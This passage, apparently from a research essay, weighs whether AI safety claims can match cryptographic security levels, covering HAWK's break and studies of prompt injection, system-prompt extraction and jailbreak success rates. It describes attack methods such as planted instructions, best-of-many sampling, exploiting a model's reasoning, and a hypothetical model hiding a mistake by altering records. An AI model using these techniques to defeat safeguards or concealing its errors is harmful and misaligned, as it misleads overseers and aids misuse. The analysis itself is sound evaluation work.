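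The rest of the framework is a proposal that depends on φ. Villa and colleagues write that φ is "not implementable", and that users, developers and regulators may disagree about how to define it. They do not assign a security level to any real system. If φ means "gives no significant help towards a weapon", nobody can compute it for a deployed model. The game could be played with a narrow rule, such as "never pay an account the user has not approved", because an ordinary program could apply it.

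The word "efficient" leaves a smaller gap. Cryptographers call an attacker efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. A finished language model has no clear equivalent of key length, and without one the definition gives no number of operations to compare with 2¹¹². The checker in the first theorem also faces an objection from cryptography. Ball, Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can detect. Villa and colleagues reply that such a model would already fail their test of ordinary use.

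### How much each reply gives away

A different proposal does produce a number. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measure an attacker's work by the number of questions put to the model. They suppose that the attacker wants to learn some target *T*, such as the developer's hidden instructions or whether an attack will succeed. Each reply provides a signal *Z*, consisting of the words of the answer and sometimes also the model's written reasoning or the probabilities it gave to each word. *I* is the mutual information between the two, which is the average amount by which one reply reduces the attacker's uncertainty about *T*. Kaneko and Baldwin's theorem states that an attacker who accepts a probability ε of failure needs at least

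*N* = log(1/ε) / *I*

queries.

If each reply leaks 0.1 nat of information (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and the attacker accepts a 1% chance of failure, the attack needs ln(100) / 0.1, or about 46 queries. Halving the leak doubles this to about 92. Lowering the accepted chance of failure, ε, to 0.01% also doubles it, because the number of queries is proportional to ln(1/ε).

If any one question can extract at most *I* of information, then *N* replies can carry at most *N* × *I* in total, even when the attacker chooses each question in the light of earlier answers. Kaneko and Baldwin start their proof from this bound, then use Fano's inequality, a standard result relating the error rate of a guess to the information it is based on, to argue that the total must reach log(1/ε).

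This last step does not work for a yes-or-no target. Suppose *T* is the result of a fair coin toss and every reply states it outright. Each reply carries one bit, so the attacker needs only one query, yet the formula gives log₂ 100, or about 6.6, which rounds up to seven. For a 1% error rate on a coin toss, Fano's inequality requires only about 0.92 bits in total, which makes the guaranteed minimum in the worked example 7 queries, not 46. The logarithmic formula does describe how the work grows when each reply gives weak, noisy evidence that the attacker has to accumulate, so 46 is better treated as a rough estimate than as a minimum. Kaneko and Baldwin's version for long hidden texts is sounder. If the target is one of 2⁴⁰ equally likely strings, an attacker with the same leak and error rate needs at least 268 queries.

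The experiments covered seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The attacks tried to jailbreak the models, extract hidden instructions, or recover text that the test's developers had made the model forget. Some attacks adapted to the model's replies, while others kept rephrasing the request, up to a limit of 2,000 queries. When attackers saw only the answer, they needed about a thousand queries to succeed. Showing them the word probabilities as well cut this to about a hundred, and showing them the reasoning cut it to a few dozen.

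If the number of queries is inversely proportional to the leak, a plot of one against the other on logarithmic scales has a slope of −1. For adaptive attacks, the average slopes for the seven models were between −0.97 and −1.03, so the relationship appears to hold for the adaptive attacks that Kaneko and Baldwin tried. For simple rephrasing, the slopes were between −0.32 and 0.26, presumably because an attacker who ignores the replies gains nothing from what they leak.

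Using it as a security level for a deployed model requires knowing *I*, which in the theorem is the leak from the most revealing question anyone could ask. Kaneko and Baldwin could only estimate the leak from the questions they asked. They trained neural networks to produce three estimates, each designed to fall at or below the true value, and took the highest. They call this conservative, but underestimating the leak overstates how many queries an attack needs. If the true leak is 0.2 nat and the estimate is 0.1, the developer will expect an attack to take 46 queries when 23 would be enough.

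The theory also fits jailbreaks awkwardly. An attacker seeking hidden instructions has to discover a fixed text, but a jailbreaker needs only a prompt that works, and may have copied one from a forum. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the authors' university in Abu Dhabi, suggests multiplying the leak by the number of queries allowed per hour to get a budget that a developer can control. It adds that a high figure will not help if the filter is weak, and that information can escape in other ways, such as through response times.

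### Candidates for a key length

Developers who found their security level too low would need some equivalent of a longer key. Kaneko and Baldwin's results suggest that hiding the model's reasoning, withholding its probabilities or making its choice of words less random might help. But each piece of information can be hidden only once, and the answer itself has to give the user some information. Raising the number of queries an attack needs from a thousand to a million would mean cutting the leak per query to a thousandth of its size.

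Building a larger model does not reliably improve security either. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following instructions, which may also make them easier to jailbreak, since many jailbreaks are elaborate instructions. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) reports that performance peaks at an intermediate model size on security tasks that depend on noticing anomalous inputs.

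The best candidate so far is the amount of computation a model does while answering. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply, and developers can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning made two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. In one test the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring inserted text that tried to make it answer "42". In another it had to answer a question from a web page containing planted instructions. Attackers succeeded less often as the model reasoned for longer, and in many of the tests their success rate approached zero. The researchers had not trained the models against the attacks.

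The benefit mostly disappeared when Zaremba and colleagues used an automated attacker to ask for help with crimes and other misuse. At every level of computation, the attacker succeeded within a few attempts, often by dropping the malicious purpose and asking for general information on the same subject. The automated grader counted the answers as harmful, although they may not have broken OpenAI's rules. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge. More time to think helps a judge apply a clear law reliably, but it cannot make up for an unclear law. In Villa and colleagues' terms, more computation helps a model satisfy φ only once somebody has specified φ.

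Forty testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five levels of computation it was using. They collected 20 working prompts at each level and then tried those prompts at the other levels.

| Level of computation | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

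The number of attempts roughly doubled between the lowest and highest levels, which in cryptography amounts to one extra bit of security. Zaremba and colleagues also found a prompt that made o1-mini think less and so become easier to attack, which is like letting the attacker shorten the key. Developers can at least monitor for unusually short reasoning.

Later work found that the benefit depends on who can see the reasoning. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) varied the length of 12 open models' reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words). With longer reasoning, one model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from about 35%. Refusals of plainly harmful requests hardly changed, and another model, Qwen3-8B, stayed near 70% throughout. When Wu and colleagues counted harmful or secret material anywhere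 in the reasoning as a failure, longer reasoning made models fail more often. On planted instructions, one model's score fell from about 90% to below 20%.

They explain this with simple probability. If each token has a chance *p* of revealing something it should not, the chance of at least one such token in *L* tokens is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴸ. With *p* at one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. How much that matters depends on the attacker's goal. A leaked password is useful wherever it appears, whereas a planted instruction may do no harm if the model reasons about it but does not follow it.

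The benefit of extra computation also depends on training. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), it helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for instance because its developers trained it on attacked data. A developer therefore cannot measure how much robustness extra computation adds to one model and assume the same for the next. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports more encouraging results for harmful requests whose parts an attacker scatters through a long text. Safe responses rose from 27.0% at low reasoning effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. Each step cut unsafe responses roughly in half, but the second more than doubled the length of the reasoning, whereas a longer AES key adds far more security for relatively little extra computation.

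More reasoning also gives attackers more to exploit. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) found that most of the nine leading reasoning models it tested resisted sustained pressure to change their answers better than ordinary models did, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. Fortune (2025) reported that an attack using a model's own reasoning to get around its safeguards succeeded more than 80% of the time in some tests.

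Answer-time computation is still the easiest of these proposals to check on a deployed model, because a developer can rerun the same attacks at each setting and count the successes. Nobody can check in advance, however, whether the gain will carry over to a new attack. *Prompt Injection Robustness* collects figures for Anthropic's models. Against Opus 4.6, a single attack through planted instructions succeeded 20.0% of the time with standard reasoning and 17.8% with extended reasoning. Against the newer Mythos Preview, the rates were 0.39% and 0.43%. Changing the model reduced the success rate more than fortyfold, while extending the reasoning made little difference on either model.

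## The view that the contrast overrates cryptography

Both sides so far have used cryptography as the standard of comparison. But cryptographers' own figures can be badly wrong, and experts disagree about how to calculate them. The figures also cover much less than an AI safety claim tries to. Most of the people who made these points were arguing about cryptography, not AI safety. The clearest recent example is HAWK, a signature scheme that was a candidate for a NIST standard until July 2026.

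### How HAWK failed

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. A team including Léo Ducas, a cryptographer at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute CWI, published it in 2022 and later entered it in NIST's search for additional post-quantum signatures. Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University in Finland, said in the talk *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) that people liked HAWK because it was fast, its signatures were just 555 bytes, and it used only whole numbers. In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST announced in *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) that HAWK had reached the third round. It was the only one of the nine candidates built on lattices.

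HAWK's secret key lists vectors that generate a standard grid of points in many dimensions. The public key gives only the lengths of those vectors and the angles between them, and an attacker who finds any set of vectors in the grid with the same lengths and angles can forge signatures. The best attack known was to search for very short vectors in the grid. For HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions proposed for real use, the designers estimated that the attacker would have to search blocks of 452 dimensions, and the work grows exponentially with that number.

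In May 2025 van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, showed that an attacker who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid could halve the size of the problem, and with it the bits of security. They did not have such a symmetry and concluded that HAWK was unaffected. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found one. The resulting attack, which two Anthropic researchers set out in Straznickas and Weis's *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, has three steps:

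1. From the public key alone, compute a second grid with half as many dimensions. One of its shortest vectors encodes the symmetry.
2. Search the second grid for its shortest vectors. For HAWK-512 this takes searches in at most 257 dimensions.
3. Use the symmetry, with van Gent and Pulles's method, to find a key that works in place of the original.

Earlier attacks on this type of problem used complex conjugation, one symmetry of the number system underlying HAWK. The new attack uses another symmetry, which replaces a number ζ with −ζ. Both symmetries are textbook material, and Saarinen noted that the HAWK team already knew most of the attack's ingredients.

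Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that finding an attack on HAWK, which had survived two years of expert review, cost about $100,000 and took about 60 hours, including checking. Several copies of Claude worked together, and one dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice specialist, and mostly gave advice on matters such as keeping track of ideas. The attack reduced the expected work of breaking HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a target for attackers, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, and the researchers recovered working secret keys.

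Anthropic showed the designers the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, and NIST's candidate page, *Round 3 Additional Signatures*, confirms the withdrawal. As The Hacker News reported, the designers agreed that the attack roughly halved the block size an attacker needed. Doubling HAWK's parameters would have repaired it but removed the efficiency that was its main attraction. Eight other candidates remained.

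Ducas did not regard HAWK as completely broken. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Ducas said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that the designers had gone "one step too far" in pursuit of efficiency. A human reached similar results later the same week. Mureau and Pellet-Mary's *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (2026), submitted to the cryptography preprint server on 30 July, describes a separate attack that needs searches in at most 385 dimensions for HAWK-512. HAWK's rating would probably have dropped that summer even without Claude, though not as far.

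### A security level is a record of attacks

Nothing about HAWK itself changed that week. Its security level fell because people now knew of a cheaper attack. Let *C* be the cost of the cheapest attack that exists, whether or not anyone has found it, and *K* the cost of the cheapest one published. Then

*C* ≤ *K*,

and the security level is log₂ *K*. It is therefore a ceiling on the algorithm's real strength, and new attacks can only lower it. The claim in the signature game covers every possible attacker, so it needs a floor under *C*. Cryptographers bridge the gap by pointing to a long record of failed attacks, as Carlini did for AES. A developer whose red team has failed to break a model relies on the same kind of evidence, usually after much less searching.

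SIKE shows how wide the gap can be. NIST advanced this key exchange method to a fourth round of evaluation in July 2022. The next month, as *Post-quantum encryption contender is taken out by single-core PC and 1 hour* reports, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it completely on one ordinary computer. The designers meant its smallest version to be about as hard to break as AES-128, but an hour on a single processor core amounts to only some 2⁴³ operations, so the attack removed more than 80 bits of supposed security. It relied on a theorem published in 1997, before the design behind SIKE was introduced in 2011.

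The gap was even wider in a contest to break McEliece, an encryption system from 1978 that relies on error-correcting codes. The hardest puzzle solved by the contest's deadline in May 2024 was labeled 83 bits. In 2026 Saarinen, experimenting with AI models, found an attack that recovered the key to a 252-bit puzzle in 6 minutes and 15 seconds on a 12-core laptop. The comparison is a little unfair, because the labels counted only the work of a brute-force search and the puzzle used unusual parameters. The attack also does not work on the version of McEliece that became an international standard in 2026. Still, the 252-bit label was about 200 bits too high as a measure of the puzzle's difficulty.

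It can also be unclear whether a published attack works. In June 2026 Cong Ling and three colleagues argued that HAWK's key could be recovered in polynomial time, which would mean that longer keys add relatively little protection. Their argument relied on four unproved assumptions, and they did not call HAWK broken. Saarinen spent about two days implementing the method with AI help. The step that depended on the fourth assumption succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a toy version of size 8, and in none of 51 trials at size 16. Ten days after the paper appeared, Saarinen published an analysis rejecting its main conclusion. Another 2026 paper proposed a fast attack on McEliece, and in August Saarinen found neither convincing evidence that it worked against the standardised version nor a clear refutation.

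### Disagreements over the count

Experts who agree on an attack may still give different figures for its cost. Straznickas and Weis calculated HAWK's strength in several ways.

| Measure | HAWK-512, before → after | HAWK-1024, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions in the largest search | 452 → 257 | 940 → 513 |
| One search, simple rule | 132 → 75 bits | 274 → 150 bits |
| One search, counting logic gates | 141 → 86 bits | 278 → 158 bits |
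| Whole attack, using the proven limit on the new method | 150 → 108 bits | 288 → 182 bits |
| Whole attack, using a heuristic estimate of the new method | 150 → 81 bits | 288 → 147 bits |

The simple rule multiplies the number of dimensions by 0.292 and ignores everything else. The gate count estimates the elementary logic operations in one search, and the totals multiply that by the number of searches. The heuristic row assumes, as the designers' method does, that an attacker will succeed sooner than anyone can prove they will. HAWK-512 therefore lost either 42 or 69 bits of security. The difference matters because 2⁸¹ is close to the 2⁸⁰ operations that Carlini thought a nation could probably manage, while 2¹⁰⁸ is far out of reach. None of the estimates includes the work of fetching data from memory.

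Anthropic's headline figure of 2³⁸ for HAWK-256 comes from the simple rule. The gate count for one search on the same version fell from 2⁷⁴ to 2⁵². The Hacker News reported that Anthropic's program was expected to take about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, which would run through roughly 2⁵² processor cycles in that time. So 2³⁸ is not the count of basic operations that the definition of a security level requires. It is useful for comparing lattice schemes with each other, but less so for comparing them with AES.

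The multiplier that converts dimensions to bits can also change. A post on NIST's discussion list, *Lattice Sieving Improvement and Concerns*, pointed out that a new quantum search method reduced it. Such a discovery affects all lattice schemes at once. For a search in 452 dimensions, lowering the multiplier by 0.01 removes about 4.5 bits.

The best-known dispute of this sort concerned Kyber-512, the smallest version of the key-exchange method that NIST later standardised as ML-KEM. To qualify for NIST's lowest security category, a scheme had to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, and NIST estimated that breaking AES-128 would take about 2¹⁴³ gates. Kyber's designers estimated 2¹⁵¹ gates for Kyber-512 but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 2¹³⁵ to 2¹⁶⁵. NIST argued that memory access made an attack harder than the gate count alone would indicate.

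In October 2023 the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, who had worked on rival submissions, accused NIST of overestimating the security of Kyber-512 by multiplying two amounts of work that it should have added. Suppose each step of an attack takes 2²⁵ operations of computing and a memory access equivalent to 2³⁵ operations. The step takes the equivalent of slightly more than 2³⁵ operations, but multiplying the two gives 2⁶⁰, which overstates the attacker's work by 25 bits. NIST disagreed and published the standard in 2024. Nobody had a practical attack on Kyber-512. The dispute was over whether it met the required security level, which is also what a standards body has to decide when it retires an algorithm by its security level.

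### What security proofs leave out

In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, first circulated in 2004, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, mathematicians who work on elliptic-curve cryptography, criticised the way their colleagues used security proofs. They objected to the term "provable security" because such proofs hold only if some underlying problem is hard, and they pointed out that proofs can contain mistakes. Cryptographers believed that a 1994 proof showed that OAEP, a widely used way of preparing messages for RSA encryption, was secure against attackers who could get ciphertexts of their choice decrypted. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof. Others later repaired it for RSA, but with a weaker guarantee.

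Koblitz and Menezes also complained that people ignored how much weaker a proof's guarantee can be than the hard problem it rests on. A proof might show only that an attacker who forges a signature with probability *ε* can solve the hard problem with probability *ε*/2³⁰. If the problem has 112 bits of security, the proof then guarantees just 82 bits for the signature scheme. The scheme may well be stronger than that, but a designer who picks a 112-bit key because of the proof is assuming security that the proof doesn't establish.

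HAWK had troubles of this kind before Claude examined it. Its designers had based their proof against forgery on a new mathematical problem, roughly that of finding one more short vector after seeing many others. Van Gent and Pulles recount that other researchers then found a symmetry that made the problem easy. The designers changed the definition so that solutions using the symmetry no longer counted. The change was reasonable, because those solutions did not help anyone forge a signature, but the proof now depended on a newer assumption. In 2026 Dao's *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* refuted a different claim in the specification, about attackers who register public keys they made themselves. HAWK's verification program hardly checked whether such keys were valid.

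These episodes weaken the idea that cryptographers begin with exact claims that never need revising. They also show why exactness is useful. Shoup could find the gap in OAEP's proof because every step was written down, and the HAWK team's change of definition is on the public record.

### Old ciphers and new public-key schemes

On the blog Cryptography Engineering, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, used the HAWK result to explain which cryptography is most exposed. He expected symmetric ciphers such as AES, where both sides share a key, to hold up well. Their designers build a structure that is quick to compute and deliberately messy, leaving attackers little to exploit. Public-key schemes need a mathematical problem that is easy in one direction and hard in the other, with a secret shortcut for the key's owner. People have found only a handful of suitable problems,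 all neatly structured, and Green thinks too few experts have studied even RSA to rule out better attacks. The risk is greatest for newer areas such as lattices and codes.

Anthropic's other main result fits this division. The same model improved an attack on a weakened AES-128 that runs 7 of the usual 10 rounds. Previous attackers had to try 256 values at one stage and look each up in a huge table. The model devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough. Computing the fingerprint takes extra work, but with other savings the attack is 200 to 800 times faster, a gain of about 8 to 10 bits. The attack still needs around 2⁸⁹ operations and 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted under one key. A machine encrypting a trillion of them a second would take more than a trillion years to finish.

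The model came up with this attack in a week, but two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct. Nobody can run the attack in full. According to The Hacker News, the researchers tested the whole method on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key and measured only parts of it on the 7-round version. Green doubted whether the speed-up would remain if someone worked out all the details.

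AES also shows that cryptographers do not use Carlini's strict definition of "broken" to decide what to retire. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published a way to recover a key from the full AES-128 in about 2¹²⁶ operations, instead of 2¹²⁸. By the strict definition AES-128 has been broken for 15 years, yet NIST still accepts it and has no plan to retire it, because a loss of two bits makes no practical difference.

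Evans's table had a single row for cryptography, with an attacker's chance of success at 2⁻¹²⁸. That figure is fair for AES after a quarter of a century of attacks, but too optimistic for a public-key scheme a few years old, and governments are now replacing RSA with much younger schemes. HAWK and SIKE were only candidates, and NIST runs its competitions to expose weak designs before anyone depends on them. Green thought it fortunate that AI had become good at codebreaking while so many new schemes were still under review. This is a good defence of NIST's process, but it is less reassuring about the standards NIST has already chosen, since ML-KEM and ML-DSA also rely on lattices. The HAWK attack does not carry over to them, but their ratings also reflect only what attackers have managed so far.

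### Components and whole systems

The contrast also compares claims that differ greatly in scope. A cryptographic security level describes one component, while a claim that a model will not help with weapons covers the model, its filters, the company's monitoring and everything users might type. A closer match on the cryptographic side would be a hospital's claim that only the patient and the doctor will read a medical record, which no hospital can express as a security level in bits.

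Encrypted products often fail while their algorithms remain sound. In 2014 security researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a programming mistake in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL. It let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, sometimes including its private keys, without breaking any cipher. Mythos Preview found flaws in several major encryption libraries before it found mathematical weaknesses in algorithms, and Anthropic attributed the library flaws to programming mistakes. Security engineers who work on whole products are therefore in much the same position as AI developers. They test, repair what they find, and cannot say how much work the next attack will take.

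The objection is fair, and it lowers the standard that a whole AI system should have to meet. But cryptographers isolated a component they could make exact claims about, and engineers can replace it without redesigning the rest of the system. AI developers have not isolated anything similar for harmful help. A filter, the most obvious candidate, has to recognise harm, so a claim about it is as hard to define as a claim about the whole system. Narrow rules for agents, such as the ban on paying unapproved accounts, come closer.

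### Whether anyone could check the failure

Defenders of the contrast can reply that even HAWK's failure was measurable and that anyone could check it. Anthropic released its program, so anyone with a large enough server can test the attack on HAWK-256 by generating a fresh key pair, running the program on the public key, and seeing whether the HAWK reference software accepts the forged signature. Green made the same point and noted that the AES result is much harder to check.

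The reply is too strong as a general description of cryptography. For the versions that people would have used, "anyone" has to mean a specialist with time to spare. No one has recovered a HAWK-512 key, and its security is now rated at 108 or 81 bits, depending on the assumptions. The proposed attack on McEliece was still unresolved in August.

The contrast does hold on the narrower point of what counts as a successful attack. In all of these disputes, cryptographers agreed that it meant recovering a key, forging a signature or decrypting a message with less work than the designers had claimed. They disagreed about whether someone had achieved it, or how to count the work. A tester who jailbreaks a language model can publish the prompt for others to rerun, at least until the developer changes the model, but rerunning it will not settle whether the reply gave significant help towards a weapon.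 HAWK's designers could withdraw the scheme within a day of publication because they had no such question to argue about.

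## Can an AI safety claim be stated precisely enough to be refuted?

Someone who breaks a signature scheme can prove it with one forgery, which a sceptic can check without trusting the attacker or understanding the attack. Even when an attack requires too much computation to run, as with HAWK-512, specialists still ask whether it would produce a forgery.

The probabilities in a cryptographic claim are also so small that a single success refutes it. If an attacker within the stated budget has one chance in trillions, nobody will attribute a forgery to luck. AI developers can rarely promise such low probabilities. Suppose a developer claims that at most 1% of attempts to get harmful help succeed. One success in 100 attempts is consistent with that claim. Five would be strong evidence against it, because a true rate of 1% would produce five or more only about 0.3% of the time. But the developer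 could reply that the 100 attempts were not a fair sample, or that some of the five answers were harmless.

### Two claims, word by word

In May 2025, Anthropic made a typical misuse claim about Claude Opus 4, saying that protections made the model robust against persistent attempts to misuse it for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low".

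| Part of the claim | Signature scheme | Misuse claim | Misalignment claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A forged signature on any message | A weapon of one of four kinds | A catastrophe |
| Where it starts | Any attacker with *t* operations and *q* queries | People who keep trying | The model itself |
| What counts as a failure | The signature check returns yes | Help that adds to what the person could do alone | Behaviour that leads to the catastrophe |
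| Degree | Probability at most *ε* | Robust | Low |

Testers can't wait for a weapon to appear, so they test the misuse claim with written requests, and someone has to decide which requests are dangerous. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI did this for its July tests. Half of the 360 requests make a harmful purpose plain. The other half are technical requests meant to be dangerous whatever the purpose. FAR.AI therefore excluded questions like how to get a gun to shoot into a crowd, which is an ordinary question without the crowd. Two outside experts rated each technical request. Their ratings were more mixed for chemistry and explosives than for the other fields, because many of the procedures have legitimate uses in industry and teaching.

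The claim also depends on who is asking. Anthropic worried about people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. A laboratory protocol that such a person could not follow might save a trained virologist months. A tester who sees only the model's reply cannot tell which kind of person will read it.

"Help" is harder still, because it depends on what the person would have managed without the model. The direct way to measure it is a trial in which one group has the model, another has only the internet, and experts judge how far each group gets. Timm and colleagues instead checked whether replies were relevant and specific enough to act on, but not whether they were accurate or how much they would add to anyone's abilities.

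The terms "robust" and "persistent" do not specify a number of attempts or an acceptable failure rate. Developers usually address this by reporting an attack success rate, which looks like the *ε* in a cryptographic claim.

### When attack success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who compare attack success rates often make the same mistake as someone who concludes that a new drug is better because its two-year survival rate is higher than an old drug's three-year rate. The paper sets two conditions for a valid comparison: the rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. Stating such a quantity properly requires a rule for what counts as success, a population of harmful requests to sample from, and a description of what the attacker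 knows and can do.

A security claim about a digital signature scheme covers every message an attacker might choose, so it doesn't depend on a sample of requests. A success rate in AI safety testing is an average over the requests the testers collected, but a real attacker cares about only a few of them.

One published comparison breaks the first condition. Its researchers had developed a jailbreak that simply varies the settings controlling how randomly a model picks its words. They reported that it worked on 89% of harmful requests to a version of the Llama 2 model, against 31% for GCG, a well-known method that searches for a string of characters to add to the request. But they had sampled eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per request, and picked the most promising one. GCG got one reply. If a request has just a 1% chance of working on each try, the chance of at least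 one success in 392 tries is

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment. A single try succeeded about 20% of the time at nearly every setting. When they counted the best of 49 tries, the success rate rose as they made the model's choice of words more random. Most of the jailbreak's apparent effectiveness therefore came from repeated tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues found much the same with a study that compared 17 jailbreak methods. On one of the safest models, the best method had succeeded on 88% of requests, and most of the others on fewer than 60%. They sent the same requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each with the model's sampling set to be very random, and got at least one success on 83%. They used a different grader, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but asking 50 times was plainly a serious attack by itself.

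The same study fails the second condition, because many of its "harmful" requests were harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how the subscription model of adult websites works. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity, and judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. A model that answers such questions gets a high attack success rate without doing anything wrong.

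Grading errors can create a difference between two equally safe models. Let *α* be the true success rate, *h* the share of real successes that the grader catches, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The reported rate will on average be

*hα* + *f*(1 − *α*).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the grader correctly judges about 80% of the replies from each. But the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the grader recognizes 76% of successful attacks on the first model and miscounts 16% of failed ones as successes, while the figures for the second model are 90% and 30%. Earlier researchers noticed such a difference in practice. Their graders often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

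These problems do not affect red-teaming that only aims to show that a failure is possible. One clear example is enough for that, much as one forgery is enough for a codebreaker. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use from their criticism. One prompt could therefore refute a developer's claim that no universal jailbreak exists, if people could agree on what the prompt had produced.

### How well graders agree

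FAR.AI's July tests provide some evidence on that. Five members of its red team labelled 600 model replies as jailbroken or not, and a second person independently labelled a fifth of them. Timm and colleagues report an agreement of 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for the agreement two people would reach by chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

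If both labels were equally common, two people labelling at random would agree on half the replies, and a kappa of 0.80 would mean that the actual labellers agreed on 90% of them. That is good agreement for a judgement of this kind, although two computers checking the same signature would agree every time.

The labellers were not specialists in weapons or pathogens. FAR.AI told them to look for detail that an expert could check, but did not ask them to judge whether it was correct. It also settled some awkward cases by rule. If a user asks for a program to overload a website and the model instead supplies a working page for stealing passwords, the reply counts as "not jailbroken", because it does not serve the attacker's goal. Another team could reasonably have decided the opposite. The kappa therefore shows that people can apply FAR.AI's definition consistently, but not that the definition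 identifies significant help towards a weapon.

People could not read every reply in a test of this size, so an AI model graded them. It scored compliance, relevance and harmful detail separately, and flagged a reply only if it passed all three. It agreed with the human labels on 89% of the 600 replies and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones, but it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. The miss rate was 11.4% for cyberattacks and 33% for biology. The biology figure is rough, since a preliminary count found 21 misses out of 61.

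These misses matter because FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal only if it reaches a threshold of 75% of the 72 requests in a field. If the grader missed a third of the successes for every jailbreak, a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% and would not count. The grader must have missed a smaller share for some jailbreaks, because it found ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. It found none for the newer Grok 4.5, but it could have missed some near the threshold.

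Timm and colleagues accept that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but they argue that this would not change how the models compare. The grader missed similar shares of jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). Its miss rate is less certain for the best-protected models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, because attacks on them rarely worked and their 200 labelled replies probably contained few jailbreaks. Still, a random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and none for Claude Fable 5, and these error rates are unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The ranking looks sound, but the counts, and the dollar costs FAR.AI derived from them, are less reliable.

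FAR.AI has shown that a misuse claim can be stated precisely enough to be refuted. One jailbreak that reached 75% would refute the claim that "None of these 1,500 jailbreaks works on 75% of these requests, by this rule." But a model that passed this test could still help someone build a weapon through a jailbreak outside the 1,500, and a model could fail the test by giving detailed answers that do not work.

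### A catastrophe as the counterexample

Only an actual catastrophe would conclusively refute the claim that the overall risk from misalignment is low. If a tester caught a model altering records to hide a mistake, Anthropic could accept that the model misbehaved and still maintain that the overall risk is low. Its argument already allows for such findings, since one of the supporting claims in its Risk Report is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

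How much a model's behaviour contributed to a harm is also a matter of judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, quotes Anthropic's earlier wording in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). That wording concerned "autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". If a model weakened a safety check and three engineers then failed to notice, people could disagree about whether the model had contributed significantly to the accident that followed. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but warned that the company's tests could miss some kinds of misaligned reasoning.

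"Low" is the least testable word in the claim. Anthropic raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low" between its first and second risk reports (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), but acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Suppose "low" meant a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and "very low" meant 0.1%. Five years without a catastrophe would have a probability of 95% under the first rating and 99.5% under the second, so such a period would barely help anyone choose between them.

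### Probably true and poorly supported

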